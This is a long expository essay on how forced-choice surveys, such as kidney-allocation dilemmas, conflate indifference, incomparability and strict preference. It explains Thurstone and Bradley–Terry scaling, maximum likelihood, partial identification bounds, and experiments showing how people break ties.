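# Inferring preferences from forced choices when "no preference" cannot be recorded

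## What a forced choice records and what it leaves out

A forced choice is a question that a person must answer by picking one option, with no way to decline or to call the options equal. Researchers in economics, psychology and computer science use such questions to learn what people value. They collect many picks and use them to fit a scale, which assigns higher numbers to the options people prefer. Some people have no preference between the options but must still pick one, and their picks enter the calculation in the same form as everyone else's.

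Suppose a survey asks which of two patients should get the one available donated kidney. The patients are the same age, have the same number of children and would gain the same number of years from a transplant, but patient A has one alcoholic drink a week and patient B has two. The page has two buttons, one for each patient, and the respondent must press one to continue.

Suppose four respondents all press the button for patient A. One has a strict preference because she thinks the lighter drinker has a slightly better claim. Another is indifferent. She thinks a drink a week makes no difference and the two claims are exactly equal, so any small improvement to one of them, such as an extra month of life from the transplant, would decide her choice.

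The third respondent suspects that the heavier drinker would benefit less from the kidney, but he also thinks that hospitals shouldn't judge people's habits, and he has no way to weigh one consideration against the other. He doesn't think either patient has a stronger claim to the kidney, but he doesn't think their claims are equal either, so the claims are incomparable to him. If one patient stood to gain an extra month of life, he might well still be unable to rank them.

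The last respondent would have skipped the question or asked for a coin flip if the form had let her. This is indecision, which is a behaviour rather than a judgement. It can result from indifference, incomparability, fatigue, not having made up one's mind yet, or the conviction that nobody should rank patients at all.

The data file records "A over B" for all four. "No preference" covers every state in which a person does not strictly prefer either option, and a tie is a recorded answer that favours neither. This form does not allow ties, so a respondent with no preference still presses a button, perhaps because patient A came first on the screen or because her hand was nearer that button, and the file does not record why.

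*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, by Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, describes studies that asked the public such questions about kidney allocation, what a driverless car should do when every option harms someone, and what makes an algorithm's predictions fair. Companies also train chatbots on people's choices between two draft answers, and some researchers now give language models forced choices to measure what the models value.

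### From picks to numbers

An option's utility is the number that a fitted scale gives it. Preferred options have higher utilities by definition, but whether the numbers mean anything more depends on the scale. If someone ranks three patients A, B and C from the strongest claim to the weakest, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 record her ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Economists call a scale ordinal when only the order carries information, so any renumbering that keeps the order is just as good. On a cardinal scale the distances also carry information, so 100, 2 and 1 would mean that A stands much further above B than B stands above C. Temperature is usually given as a comparison, because converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the numbers, but a rise that is twice as large as another in Celsius is also twice as large in Fahrenheit.

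The economist Lionel Robbins thought he could feel how much more he liked one painting than another. He preferred a Rembrandt to a Holbein far less than he preferred a Holbein to a Munnings. Rothbard (1956) retells the story in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* and endorses Oskar Lange's earlier reply that a choice shows which painting ranks higher, but not by how much.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a way round this by adding gambles. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, and must choose between B for certain and a coin flip that yields A or C. If she prefers B, and her utilities are to describe her choices between gambles as well, then

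u(B) > ½u(A) + ½u(C), which rearranges to u(B) − u(C) > u(A) − u(B).

The step from C up to B is therefore larger than the step from B up to A. To get a number for B, the researcher sets u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0 and varies the odds until the chooser is indifferent between B and the gamble. If that happens when the chance of A is 0.8, then u(B) = 0.8. A researcher who allows only forced choices has to guess the point of indifference from where her choices switch.

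Surveys like the kidney one mostly infer their distances from how often people pick one option over another. They do this with a preference model, a fitted formula that gives the probability of each answer from the utilities of the options. In the simplest version, which has no randomness, Keswani and colleagues write the response to a pair of cases x and x′ as 1 if u(x) > u(x′) and as 0 otherwise. A 0 therefore covers both people who prefer x′ and people for whom the two utilities are equal. Taken literally, the formula implies that an indifferent person always picks the second case, though a real person may not. The formula cannot represent a respondent who finds the patients incomparable, because two numbers are always either equal or unequal, with one larger than the other.

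A model fitted to forced choices assigns a number to every option, even when people had no preference between them. Two estimates are almost never exactly equal, so the model will rank patient A above or below patient B. Someone who sees only the finished scale cannot tell whether the gap comes from people who thought a weekly drink mattered or from people who thought it didn't and pressed the left button.

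Most uses also involve aggregation, which means applying a rule that turns many people's answers or fitted utilities into one collective ranking or decision. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Anna, Basel and Cora must decide by majority between planting trees and building a playground. Anna strictly prefers the trees, and Basel and Cora are indifferent. If each person must name a single option, Basel and Cora can answer in four ways, and in one of them both name the playground. The playground then wins by two votes to one, although nobody prefers it and Anna is worse off. If Basel and Cora may name both options, the trees win.

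### Can a choice ever show indifference?

The same puzzle arises outside surveys for the many economists who define preferring A to B as being disposed to choose A when both are available. This definition is appealing because choices, unlike feelings, can be observed. But a person who must take one of two options will always take one, so under this definition it is hard to see what indifference could look like.

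In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage starts his theory of rational decision from what is in effect a forced choice. Loosely speaking, a person prefers one act to another if he would choose it when required to decide between the two, with no other act available. Savage immediately calls this procedure not entirely adequate, because the person may regard the acts as equivalent, in which case nobody should treat his choice as significant.

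His remedy is to attach an arbitrarily small bonus to one of two acts between which the person seems indifferent, so that the act brings the bonus whatever the circumstances turn out to be. If he really is indifferent, he will now choose whichever act has the bonus. Danan, in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, adds that if the person strictly prefers the first act to the second, a small enough bonus on the second should not change his choice. In the kidney survey, the bonus could be an extra month alive after the transplant. An indifferent respondent gives the kidney to whichever patient would gain the extra month. A respondent who cares about the weekly drink still chooses A if the extra time for B is short enough.

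No finite number of questions can complete the test. A respondent who switches for a bonus of a month has shown only that the drink matters less to her than a month does, and she might not switch for a day. Savage's deeper doubt was that the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus for this person, which is a fact about her preferences, so the definition is to some extent circular. He still preferred it to the obvious alternative of asking people whether they chose haphazardly or from a definite feeling. He found that "especially objectionable" because he wanted to settle what a person prefers by her decisions rather than by her answers about her inner life.

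Under Savage's first postulate, at least one of any two acts is not preferred to the other, and a person who prefers neither is indifferent. This rules out incomparability by assumption. Savage considered letting some pairs be incomparable, which would do justice to sensations of "indecision or vacillation" that people may be reluctant to identify with indifference. He conjectured that this would prove a blind alley, losing much power for little gain in realism, but added that only an enthusiastic exploration could show whether he was right. Researchers have since built tests that try to distinguish indifference from incomparability, some of them derived from his own bonus.

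Murray Rothbard held an extreme version of the view that choice defines preference. He belonged to the Austrian school, whose members try to deduce economics from the fact that people act for a purpose. His principle of demonstrated preference holds that an actual choice reveals what the person ranked higher at that moment. Someone who spends an hour at a concert instead of a film, for example, ranked the concert higher. Rothbard concluded that no action can demonstrate indifference, because every action is a choice and "every choice signifies a definite preference". A man who is indifferent between 5.1 and 5.2 ounces of butter will have no occasion to act on the difference.

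One standard counterexample to Rothbard's view is Buridan's ass, which starves midway between two equally attractive bales of hay. Rothbard replied that the ass has a third option, starving, which it ranks last. It will therefore let chance decide between the bales, and the flip of a coin then "has enabled him to establish a preference". Rothbard also rejected a proposal to offer a person the same choice repeatedly and call her indifferent if she takes each option half the time. He objected that this assumes her ranking stays the same from one occasion to the next, which nothing guarantees.

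If a coin toss can establish a preference, then "she prefers A" means only "she took A". Rothbard accepted this. He wrote that psychologists may care whether a man chose A because he strongly preferred it or because he tossed a coin, but that the difference is immaterial to economics. A hospital that wants to know whether the public thinks a weekly drink should count against a patient clearly needs to know which answers reflect a real preference.

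Rothbard would also have objected to using his doctrine to justify fitting scales to survey answers. He thought that choices could establish only how a person ranks options, not the distances between them. He dismissed questionnaires about preferences as absurd because people value things differently when they talk about them than when they choose, and may not tell the truth. Anyone who treats every survey pick as a real preference and then interprets the distances between options needs arguments that Rothbard did not supply.

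The philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known objection to the Austrian position in *On Austrian methodology* (1977). He argued that an economics without indifference cannot state the law of diminishing marginal utility, which the Austrians regarded as fundamental. The law holds that each additional unit of a good is worth less to a person than the one before, so it needs a notion of units of the same good. But two pounds of butter, Nozick argued, are units of the same good only if people are indifferent between them. Wysocki (2021), in *The problem of indifference and homogeneity in Austrian economics*, shows that defining units of the same good as whatever units obey the law does not solve the problem, because the law would then be true by definition and have no content.

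Nozick also used the Austrians' own writing to argue that a person can choose without a preference. Ludwig von Mises, Rothbard's teacher, had written that when a person must give up one unit of a stock, all the units count as equally useful and valuable. But the person still gives up a particular unit, perhaps at random. In a comment that Hoppe (2005) quotes in *A Note on Preference and Indifference in Economic Analysis*, Nozick says that the person does not prefer giving up this unit to giving up another.

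Nozick made the related point that someone may be indifferent between doing a thing now and doing it later, and still do it now. According to an article on Mises Wire, the online magazine of the Mises Institute, he concluded that action can show a weak preference, meaning that the person either prefers what she did or is indifferent, but need not show a strong one. The article's reply repeats Rothbard's principle that the preference scale exists only at the moment of choice and consists of that choice.

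Austrian economists have tried to improve on this. Walter Block argued that a hundred pounds of butter are all alike until the owner parts with one. There are then two goods, the pound he gives up and the ninety-nine he keeps, and he has shown that he prefers the latter. Hoppe found this ad hoc, since the butter has not changed. He argued instead that if the pounds are all the same to the owner, his action is simply giving away a pound of butter, and the fact that it was pound number 72 is not part of that action. Similarly, a mother who loves her two drowning sons equally but can save only one does not show that she loves Peter more by rescuing him. She shows that she prefers one rescued child to none. The debate has continued, and Wysocki, in *Rejoinder to Block on indifference*, complains that Block's idea of choice comes close to behaviourism.

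Hoppe's solution may well save the Austrian law, but it does not help anyone who has only a file of forced choices. He holds that the right description of an act depends on what the person thinks she is doing. An indifferent respondent in the kidney survey thinks she is giving the kidney to one of the two patients, or perhaps just getting to the next page. The file records only that she gave it to A rather than B, which on Hoppe's account is not part of what she did.

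Nozick's weaker reading, that whoever picks A finds A at least as good as B, still infers too much from the recorded choice. It holds for respondents who prefer A or are indifferent, but not for those who find the two patients incomparable, because they do not think A's claim is at least as good as B's. If people never press the wrong button or choose against their preferences, a pick of A shows only that the person does not strictly prefer B.

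## Fitting a utility scale to forced choices

A scale fitted to forced choices gets its distances from inconsistency in the answers. The fit places two options close together if they split respondents 51 to 49, and further apart if the split is 90 to 10. To turn a split into a distance, a researcher needs a theory of why the answers vary.

### Noisy comparisons

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published such a theory in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He started from the fact that a person who compares the same two samples repeatedly does not always give the same answer. He proposed that a sample makes a slightly different impression each time someone sees it. These impressions scatter around a most common value, and the person picks whichever sample makes the better impression at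 that moment. The sample that is usually less impressive therefore sometimes wins, and it wins more often when the two are close.

This is a random utility model, in which a person picks the option whose utility plus random noise is higher. The most common impression plays the part of the utility, and the scatter around it is the noise. Thurstone gave the noise a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. In his simplest case every option has the same amount of noise, and the noise in one impression is unrelated to the noise in the other. If the standard deviation of the noise is 1, then

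P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / √2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The √2 appears because each comparison involves two lots of noise, one per option, and the difference between them varies more than either does alone.

Thurstone wrote his law for experiments in which "no 'equal' judgments are allowed". He assumed that a person picks whichever option makes the better impression, however small the difference. He admitted that this was probably not quite correct for very small differences, but he considered the problem minor and ignored it. Later statisticians built models with a category for ties.

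The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the main alternative in 1952. Bradley worked on taste tests, where judging is easier and tires the palate less if people try only a few samples at a time, as Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains. The Bradley–Terry model is

P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))).

It looks simpler in terms of odds. If 75 people pick A and 25 pick B, the odds are 3 to 1, and the model sets the logarithm of the odds equal to the difference in utility:

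ln(P(A over B) / P(B over A)) = u(A) − u(B).

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used the same formula to rate chess players in the late 1920s. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than a dozen derivations of the formula, one of which shows how it relates to Thurstone's. Suppose a person's impression of an option is made up of many small stimuli. If the impression is their average, the noise is close to normal, which gives Thurstone's model. If the impression is the strongest of them, the noise typically follows a lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution. The difference between two such noises follows the logistic curve, which gives Bradley–Terry. The logistic and normal curves look much alike, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fitted models are usually very similar. Bradley preferred his own model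 partly because statisticians had extended it in more directions.

### Maximum likelihood

Suppose a survey collects 100 answers about each pair of three patients, A, B and C. A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by the same margin, and A beats C by 69 to 31.

For any utilities that a researcher might propose, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each answer. If the answers are independent of one another, multiplying the 300 probabilities gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole data file under those utilities. The first pair contributes

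P(A over B)⁶⁰ × P(B over A)⁴⁰,

and the other two pairs contribute similar terms. Bradley builds the likelihood in this way and states that it does not allow answers of "no preference". Each answer multiplies in the probability of one pick or of the opposite pick, and there is no term for anything else.

Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the utilities that make the observed answers most probable. Computers usually maximise the logarithm of the likelihood, which peaks at the same utilities and turns the long product of probabilities into a sum.

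The odds of A over B are 60/40 = 1.5, and ln 1.5 is about 0.405, so A stands 0.405 above B on the utility scale. The split between B and C is the same, so B stands 0.405 above C, and A stands 0.81 above C. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for A over C, or a share of 2.25/3.25 = 69.2 percent. In the survey, 69 percent chose A. The first two splits did not guarantee this match, because respondents could have divided on A and C in any proportion. The statistician I. J. Good derived the whole model in 1955 from the rule that odds multiply along a chain.

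Fitting all three splits at once by maximum likelihood gives a gap of 0.402 between neighbours, which implies shares of 59.9, 59.9 and 69.1 percent. With these utilities, the 300 answers are about 90,000 times more probable than if every respondent had flipped a coin. Thurstone's model, fitted to the first two splits, predicts 69.4 percent for A over C, so these data cannot show which kind of noise is right.

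At the maximum, each option's expected number of picks under the model equals the number it received, which here is 129 for A, 100 for B and 71 for C. The fit depends only on these totals and the number of comparisons for each pair.

### Where the zero and the unit come from

Adding 10 to the utilities of all three patients changes none of the predictions, because the formulas contain only differences. The researcher therefore has to choose a zero, for instance by setting u(B) = 0 or making the utilities sum to zero. Because this zero is arbitrary, a patient with a utility of 0.8 does not have twice the claim of one with 0.4, and a negative utility does not mean that anyone thought the patient undeserving.

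The unit is also arbitrary. If every utility doubles and the noise doubles too, every respondent makes the same choices. Large utilities with large noise therefore cannot be distinguished from small utilities with small noise, however many forced choices are collected. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, lists this "scale shift" and the "location shift" of the zero as the two things to settle when specifying a choice model. The standard solution is to fix the size of the noise and measure utilities relative to it. The 60–40 split comes out as 0.41 on the Bradley–Terry scale and 0.36 on Thurstone's, mainly because the two models fix the noise at different sizes.

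Distance on the scale therefore measures how consistently people pick one option over the other. If a hundred people are offered a choice between £10 and £10.01, nearly all of them will take £10.01. The fitted scale will put a wide gap between the two offers, although hardly anyone cares about a penny. Someone with job offers in two different cities may care a great deal about the decision and still change her mind from day to day. If a researcher asked her every day for a month, the fitted scale might put the two jobs close together.

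Anything that makes answers less consistent also shrinks the distances. If the respondents in the kidney survey were in a hurry, a pair that would have split 60–40 might split 55–45. The gap would then fall from 0.41 to 0.20, even though nobody's values had changed. Keswani and colleagues distinguish this kind of noise, which affects the answer to a particular question, from "preference noise", where the weight a person gives to drinking or age varies from one question to the next. Fitting a single scale to many people also treats their disagreements as noise.

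The amount of noise may also differ between options. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone describes three specimens for which 71 percent of judgements favour B over A and 71 percent favour C over B. A model that assumes equal noise spaces them evenly. But if impressions of B vary one and a half times as much as impressions of A, and impressions of C vary one and a half times as much as those of B, the step from B to C is one and a half times as long as the step from A to B, because noisier impressions require a larger difference to produce the same percentage.

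The distances that von Neumann and Morgenstern obtained from gambles depend instead on the risks a person would accept to get a better outcome. There is no general reason for them to match distances that depend on how consistently she picks the same option.

### Weights and exchange rates

Separate utilities for A, B and C are of little use to a hospital whose next patient was not in the survey. Most studies of moral choices therefore describe each option by its attributes and make its utility a weighted sum of them. For the kidney survey this might be

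u = w₁ × age + w₂ × drinks per week + w₃ × dependants.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bradley Terry model* credits A. Springall with a version of this kind. The researcher now estimates three weights instead of one number per patient, again by maximum likelihood. Only the differences between the two patients matter, so an attribute they share does not affect the comparison.

Suppose the weights are −0.04 per year of age, −0.10 per weekly drink and +0.30 per dependant. One patient is 40, has two drinks a week and has one dependant. The other is 50, doesn't drink and has no dependants. The younger patient gains 0.40 for age, loses 0.20 for drinking and gains 0.30 for the dependant, for a lead of 0.50. The model predicts that 62 percent of respondents will choose the younger patient.

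Dividing one weight by another gives an exchange rate. A dependant is worth 0.30/0.04 = 7.5 years of age, so a patient who is seven and a half years older than another but has one more dependant has the same utility. Similarly, a dependant offsets three drinks a week. These ratios do not depend on the arbitrary unit of the scale. If a second group of respondents has the same values but is more careless in all its answers, every weight shrinks by the same factor and the exchange rates do not change. Exchange rates are therefore easier to compare across surveys than the weights themselves.

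Exchange rates depend on the weighted sum being the right formula. The weighted sum counts the year from 20 to 21 as much as the year from 70 to 71, and the first weekly drink as much as the tenth. A ratio is also unstable when its denominator is close to zero. If the true weight of a drink is −0.01, a dependant offsets 30 drinks. If it is −0.02, a dependant offsets 15, and if it is zero, no number of drinks balances a dependant. An attribute that most people think irrelevant can therefore easily produce a large exchange rate that would be very different in the next sample.

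The formula also produces an exchange rate for people who would not trade one attribute for the other at any rate. A respondent might always favour the patient with more dependants and look at age only when the numbers are equal. If the patients in the survey never differ by more than 40 years, any weight on a dependant that is more than 40 times the weight on a year of age will reproduce all her choices. Her answers therefore fit an exchange rate of 41 years per dependant as well as they fit one of 4,000.

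### When everyone picks the same option

Her answers also leave the model without a finite estimate, which can happen even with a single pair. Suppose that all 100 respondents pick A over B. The likelihood, P(A over B)¹⁰⁰, is 0.51 if the gap in utility is 5 and 0.995 if the gap is 10. It keeps rising towards 1 as the gap widens, so no finite gap maximises it. Statisticians call this complete separation when the model has attributes and some weighted sum of them predicts every pick correctly, as happens with the respondent who puts dependants first.

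When each option has its own utility, the estimates are finite if and only if, for every way of dividing the options into two groups, each group contains an option that has beaten an option in the other group at least once. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes this condition to a 1957 result by Ford.

To show what happens when this fails, Bradley alters the results of a real taste test of four versions of a product so that tasters always prefer versions 2 and 3 to versions 1 and 4. The gap between the two groups becomes infinite, but the gaps within each group stay finite. For example, tasters still split 46 to 17 between versions 2 and 3, and that split alone now determines the distance between them.

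Fang and colleagues describe two remedies. The researcher can subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood. The penalty grows with the square of the utilities, so extreme values add more to it than to the log-likelihood. Or she can start with a prior, a probability distribution for how plausible she finds different utilities before seeing the answers. A normal prior centred on zero has the same effect on the best estimate as a squared penalty. Either remedy guarantees a finite estimate, but its size then depends largely on the penalty or prior she chooses. The table shows the results of applying three normal priors to the gap between A and B, each with 100 answers.

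| Standard deviation of the prior | Gap after a 60–40 split | Gap after a 100–0 split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 7.2 |

The prior barely affects the 60–40 gap. But the 100–0 gap is about nine times as large as the 60–40 gap under the first prior and about eighteen times as large under the last, even though the choices are the same. The number of respondents also matters. If 1,000 people all pick A, the first prior gives a gap of 5.2 instead of 3.4.

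### Checking the fit

Fitting the model produces utilities even when the model describes the data poorly. Suppose the three kidney pairs had split 69–31 for A over B, 69–31 for B over C and only 60–40 for A over C. Each patient would have the same total number of picks as before, so the fitted utilities would be identical and the model would again predict about 60, 60 and 69. All three predictions would be wrong by about nine points. If the model were correct, errors this large would occur by chance in only about one in a thousand surveys.

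Bradley therefore recommends comparing the predicted counts with the observed ones. In the original taste test, tasters made 372 comparisons covering five of the six possible pairs. The model predicted that version 1 would beat version 2 in 24 of 140 comparisons, and version 1 won 28. A chi-square test, which adds up such discrepancies across the five pairs, gave no reason to doubt the model. The same utilities imply that 62 percent of tasters would prefer version 3 to version 4, the pair they had not compared.

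Researchers also commonly check held-out accuracy by fitting the model to some of the answers and counting how many of the others it predicts correctly. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, did something similar with reward models, which learn to score a chatbot's answers from choices that people and other models made between pairs of answers. On a benchmark outside the training data, a smaller model identified the preferred answer 73 percent of the time and a larger one 86 percent.

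Accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing how divided the answers were. In the original kidney example, even a perfect model could only predict the majority's pick each time, and it would be right about 63 percent of the time. A much cruder model would score much higher on a survey full of easy questions.

Researchers also look for circular triples, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of utilities can reproduce such a circle, since u(A) would have to be larger than itself. If people really prefer options in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, the Bradley–Terry model is the wrong model. Researchers should compare the rate of circles with the rate that random choices would produce. Someone who flips a coin for every pair will produce a circle in only a quarter of triples, so finding no circle in 75 percent of triples is no evidence of consistency.

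Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied checks of this kind to the language model GPT-5.1. He wrote 144 short descriptions of how an AI system might behave towards learners and asked GPT-5.1 to choose between every possible pair ten times, answering only "A" or "B". Of the triples he sampled, 99.78 percent were not circular, and a version of Thurstone's model matched the direction of 92.79 percent of the choices. This fit is a demanding test of whether the choices follow a single scale, because fewer than 300 fitted numbers have to account for 10,296 pairs. Autenrieth concludes that GPT-5.1 has highly coherent preferences.

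Coherent picks can come from a respondent who has no strict preferences. Suppose a respondent thinks all the patients in the kidney survey have equal claims, but because she has to press a button each time, she always chooses the younger patient. Her picks contain no cycles, because age puts the patients in a single order, and a model with a weight on age will predict every held-out answer correctly. A second respondent, who is convinced that younger patients should always come first, gives the same answers. Both checks test whether picks follow a stable rule, so they can't distinguish his conviction from her way of breaking ties. Savage's small bonus, given to the older patient, would distinguish them because it would change her answer but not his.

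## What the fitted scale makes of people with no preference

The people who pick A in a forced choice include some who prefer A and some who have no preference. Let s_A be the share of all respondents who strictly prefer A, s_B the share who strictly prefer B, and s_0 the share with no preference, so that the three add up to 1. The tie-breaking share, t, is the fraction of people with no preference who pick A when they have to choose. If everyone with a preference acts on it, the forced share for A is

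f = s_A + t·s_0.

A researcher who has only forced choices observes f but not s_A, s_0 or t, so she has one equation with three unknowns. More respondents would make her estimate of f more precise but would not help her separate the unknowns.

### What the forced share rules out

If 55 percent of respondents pick A, perhaps 55 percent prefer A and 45 percent prefer B. Or perhaps nobody has a preference and 55 percent happened to press A. It could even be that nobody prefers A, 45 percent prefer B, and the rest have no preference but all pick A. In that case the fitted scale puts the two options in the wrong order.

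Everyone who prefers A picks A, so s_A is at most f, but it could be as low as 0. By the same reasoning, s_B is between 0 and 1 − f. The upper limits can be useful. For example, if 95 percent pick patient A, at most 5 percent strictly prefer patient B.

The range narrows if the researcher can learn s_0 from somewhere else, such as a second survey that allows ties. People with no preference contribute between 0 and s_0 to A's share, which leaves between f − s_0 and f for the people who prefer A. Since s_A cannot be negative or exceed 1 − s_0 either,

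max(0, f − s_0) ≤ s_A ≤ min(f, 1 − s_0).

If 80 percent of respondents have no preference, s_A can be at most 0.20. A forced share of 0.55 is consistent with any s_A from 0 to 0.20, so it doesn't narrow the range. A forced share of 0.95 puts s_A between 0.15 and 0.20, so A leads B by at least three to one among people who have a preference.

The researcher can be sure that A leads among these people only if A would still win without all the picks that people with no preference could have made for it. This requires f − s_0 > 1 − f, or s_0 < 2f − 1. A 60–40 split is therefore enough only if fewer than 20 percent of respondents have no preference, and a 51–49 split only if fewer than 2 percent do.

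Econometricians call this partial identification, because the data narrow the answer to a range, not a single number. Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski worked out the general case in 1995. They treated a data file as a mixture of true values and errors, a setup that *Skip sequencing* (2008) calls "a formalism without content" until the researcher adds assumptions about the errors. In a forced-choice survey, the tie-breaking picks correspond to the errors, although a person with no preference has no true pick that could have been recorded wrongly.

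The researcher can bound s_A without knowing exactly how many answers are of this kind. *Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (2026) explains that Horowitz and Manski's bounds require only a known ceiling on the share. If she is confident that at most 10 percent of respondents have no preference, a 60–40 split puts s_A between 50 and 60 percent. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) points out that the ceiling must be below 100 percent, since otherwise every pick might be a tie-break.

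Researchers can sometimes recover utilities from richer data without learning how people break ties. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) proves this for a model in which people receive information before they choose. If a researcher compares an option with a finely graded series of alternatives, ties affect only isolated points in the series, so she can still work out the utilities. But even a complete record of choices between two options does not determine the tie-breaking rule. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) models people who find options incomparable, or are indifferent between them, when the options are close together in an ordering. Its method needs data from more than one occasion to estimate how these people randomise, but most surveys ask each respondent about a given pair only once.

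### Fifteen, five and eighty

Suppose that 15 of 100 respondents prefer patient A, 5 prefer patient B and 80 have no preference. The Bradley–Terry model, fitted only to the 20 people with a preference, gives a utility gap of ln(15/5), or 1.10. The table shows what happens when the other 80 must also choose.

| How the 80 choose | t | Picks for A and B | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All follow a cue that favours B | 0 | 15–85 | −1.73 |
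| They flip coins | 0.5 | 55–45 | 0.20 |
| They split like the people with a preference | 0.75 | 75–25 | 1.10 |
| All follow a cue that favours A | 1 | 95–5 | 2.94 |

Coin flips shrink the gap from 1.10 to 0.20 but do not change which option leads. When t = ½, the formula gives f − (1 − f) = s_A − s_B, so A's lead in forced picks, 10 points here, equals the share of the population that prefers A minus the share that prefers B. Even if all 20 people with a preference favoured A, the split would be only 60–40 and the gap 0.41, the same as if 60 people firmly preferred A and 40 firmly preferred B.

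If everyone with no preference follows the same trivial cue, the gap between A and B can widen or reverse. When the cue favours A, the gap is nearly three times as wide as it is among people with a preference, and about fifteen times as wide as it is with coin flips. When the cue favours B, the scale puts B far above A, even though three times as many people prefer A. The cue might be a single weekly drink. In the kidney surveys in *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), that decided most forced answers, although most respondents chose a coin flip when they could.

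A forced survey matches the opinions of people with a preference only if people without one happen to split in the same proportion. Researchers assume this when they drop the ties from a survey and expect the remaining picks to match a forced survey. If they count each tie as half a vote for each option, they assume that people with no preference split evenly (t = ½).

McElfresh and colleagues give an example in which the choice of assumption matters. X beats Y by 10 votes to 6 in a forced vote. When voters can also say they are undecided, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and 7 people are undecided. Y now wins whether the 7 undecided votes are dropped or split equally. If the same people voted both times, 6 of the 7 must have picked X when they had to choose. The researchers tested both assumptions by giving 15 kidney questions to one group with a coin-flip option and to another group without it.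 They rejected both assumptions.

They also propose a model of how an undecided person answers a form that doesn't let her say so. With some probability she reconsiders until she settles on one option, and otherwise she picks at random. Suppose the 80 people in the example settle on A three times as often as on B when they reconsider, matching the split among people with a preference. Then t lies between ½ and ¾, and between 55 and 75 percent of all respondents pick A. Such a model cannot produce the 95–5 split or the reversal, because it includes no cue that sways people only when they have no preference.

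### The 50–50 defence

Many researchers would argue that a random utility model does not need a separate category for ties. An indifferent person picks A about half the time, so the fitted model gives the two options equal utilities, which is how it represents indifference. Researchers who measure the values of language models have defended forced choices in the same way.

The defence has a long history. Slovic (1974) found in *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives* that most theories of choice took a probability of one half to mean equal utility. Theorists had paid less attention to the converse, that equal utility leads to a probability of one half, but they seemed to expect it too. One predicted that someone choosing between two very different vacations of similar total value would pick each with a probability near one half.

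The defence works if people break ties at random, because the compression is then not a flaw for a researcher who wants to know how the population as a whole leans. If 80 out of 100 people do not care which patient gets the kidney, that is a good reason to place the two patients close together on the scale.

It also works if people press whichever button comes first, as long as each option comes first equally often. *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice* (Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues, 2020) included two identical medical projects, U and V, in a series of choices. In the first study, U always came first and 61 percent of participants picked it. A Bradley–Terry model would place U 0.45 above its duplicate. In the second study, the order varied and 47 percent picked U, which is not significantly different from half.

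Balancing the order does not remove cues in the options themselves. Patient A is the lighter drinker whether shown on the left or the right of the screen. If people with no preference choose the lighter drinker, t stays close to 1 even when the order is perfectly balanced.

### How people break ties

Slovic tested whether people choose at random between options that they value equally. In his first experiment, 41 students filled in a missing number to make two baseball players equally valuable to their teams. For example, they might state how many home runs one player needed to make up for his lower batting average. At two later sessions they ranked several players, including the two they had made equal. If they had chosen at random, about 10 of the 41 would have put the player with the better batting average ahead both times. But 22 did, and only 6 put the other player ahead both times.

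In a second experiment, 101 students made ten such pairs equal, from gift packages to car tyres, and then chose one option from each pair. In 78 percent of choices, they picked the option that was better on the dimension they considered more important. The figure ranged from 64 percent for athletes to 88 percent for gift packages.

The students may not have made the options equal. They may have given the important dimension too little weight when filling in the number and corrected for this when they chose. Slovic therefore asked 11 colleagues to assume that one typist's better work exactly cancelled out another's greater speed, and 10 of them picked the typist with the better work. Some of their explanations suggested that they had ignored the assumption, so he interviewed another six people and held them to it. One refused to choose and suggested flipping a coin, and the other five picked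 the typist with the better work.

Slovic concluded that people resolve choices between equal options on grounds that are easy to explain and justify. He left open whether they choose this way in general or only to break ties. If they do so in general, a forced choice between equal options is at least some evidence of how they will choose between unequal ones. But if they use the tie-breaker only for ties, the weight a model gives it is a poor measure of what they would give up for it.

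Erlandsson and colleagues applied the method to moral choices. In their second study, 435 American participants read about pairs of medical projects and wrote how many patients one project had to treat to be exactly as attractive as another that treated 100. They then chose between the projects they had matched. The researchers told them to choose randomly if they found the projects equally attractive, and provided a random number generator. The table covers participants who had written 100, declaring the two groups of patients equal. Its last column gives the gap that a Bradley–Terry model would fit to their picks alone.

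| Comparison | Share of participants who declared the groups equal | Share of these who picked the first group | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children or adults | 57% | 88% | 1.99 |
| Women or men | 95% | 82% | 1.54 |
| Runners and dieters or smokers and drinkers | 46% | 83% | 1.61 |
| Americans or Germans | 81% | 90% | 2.16 |
| Existing or future patients | 15% | 98% | 4.01 |
| No side effect or a small risk of a deadly one | 26% | 97% | 3.56 |
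| Certain death or a 30% chance of survival if untreated | 15% | 52% | 0.06 |

If these people had no preference, the third column measures t directly. Only in the last comparison is t close to one half, and even for that comparison the first study, with Swedish students, found 77 percent. Because t differs so much between attributes, a researcher cannot apply one correction to the whole scale.

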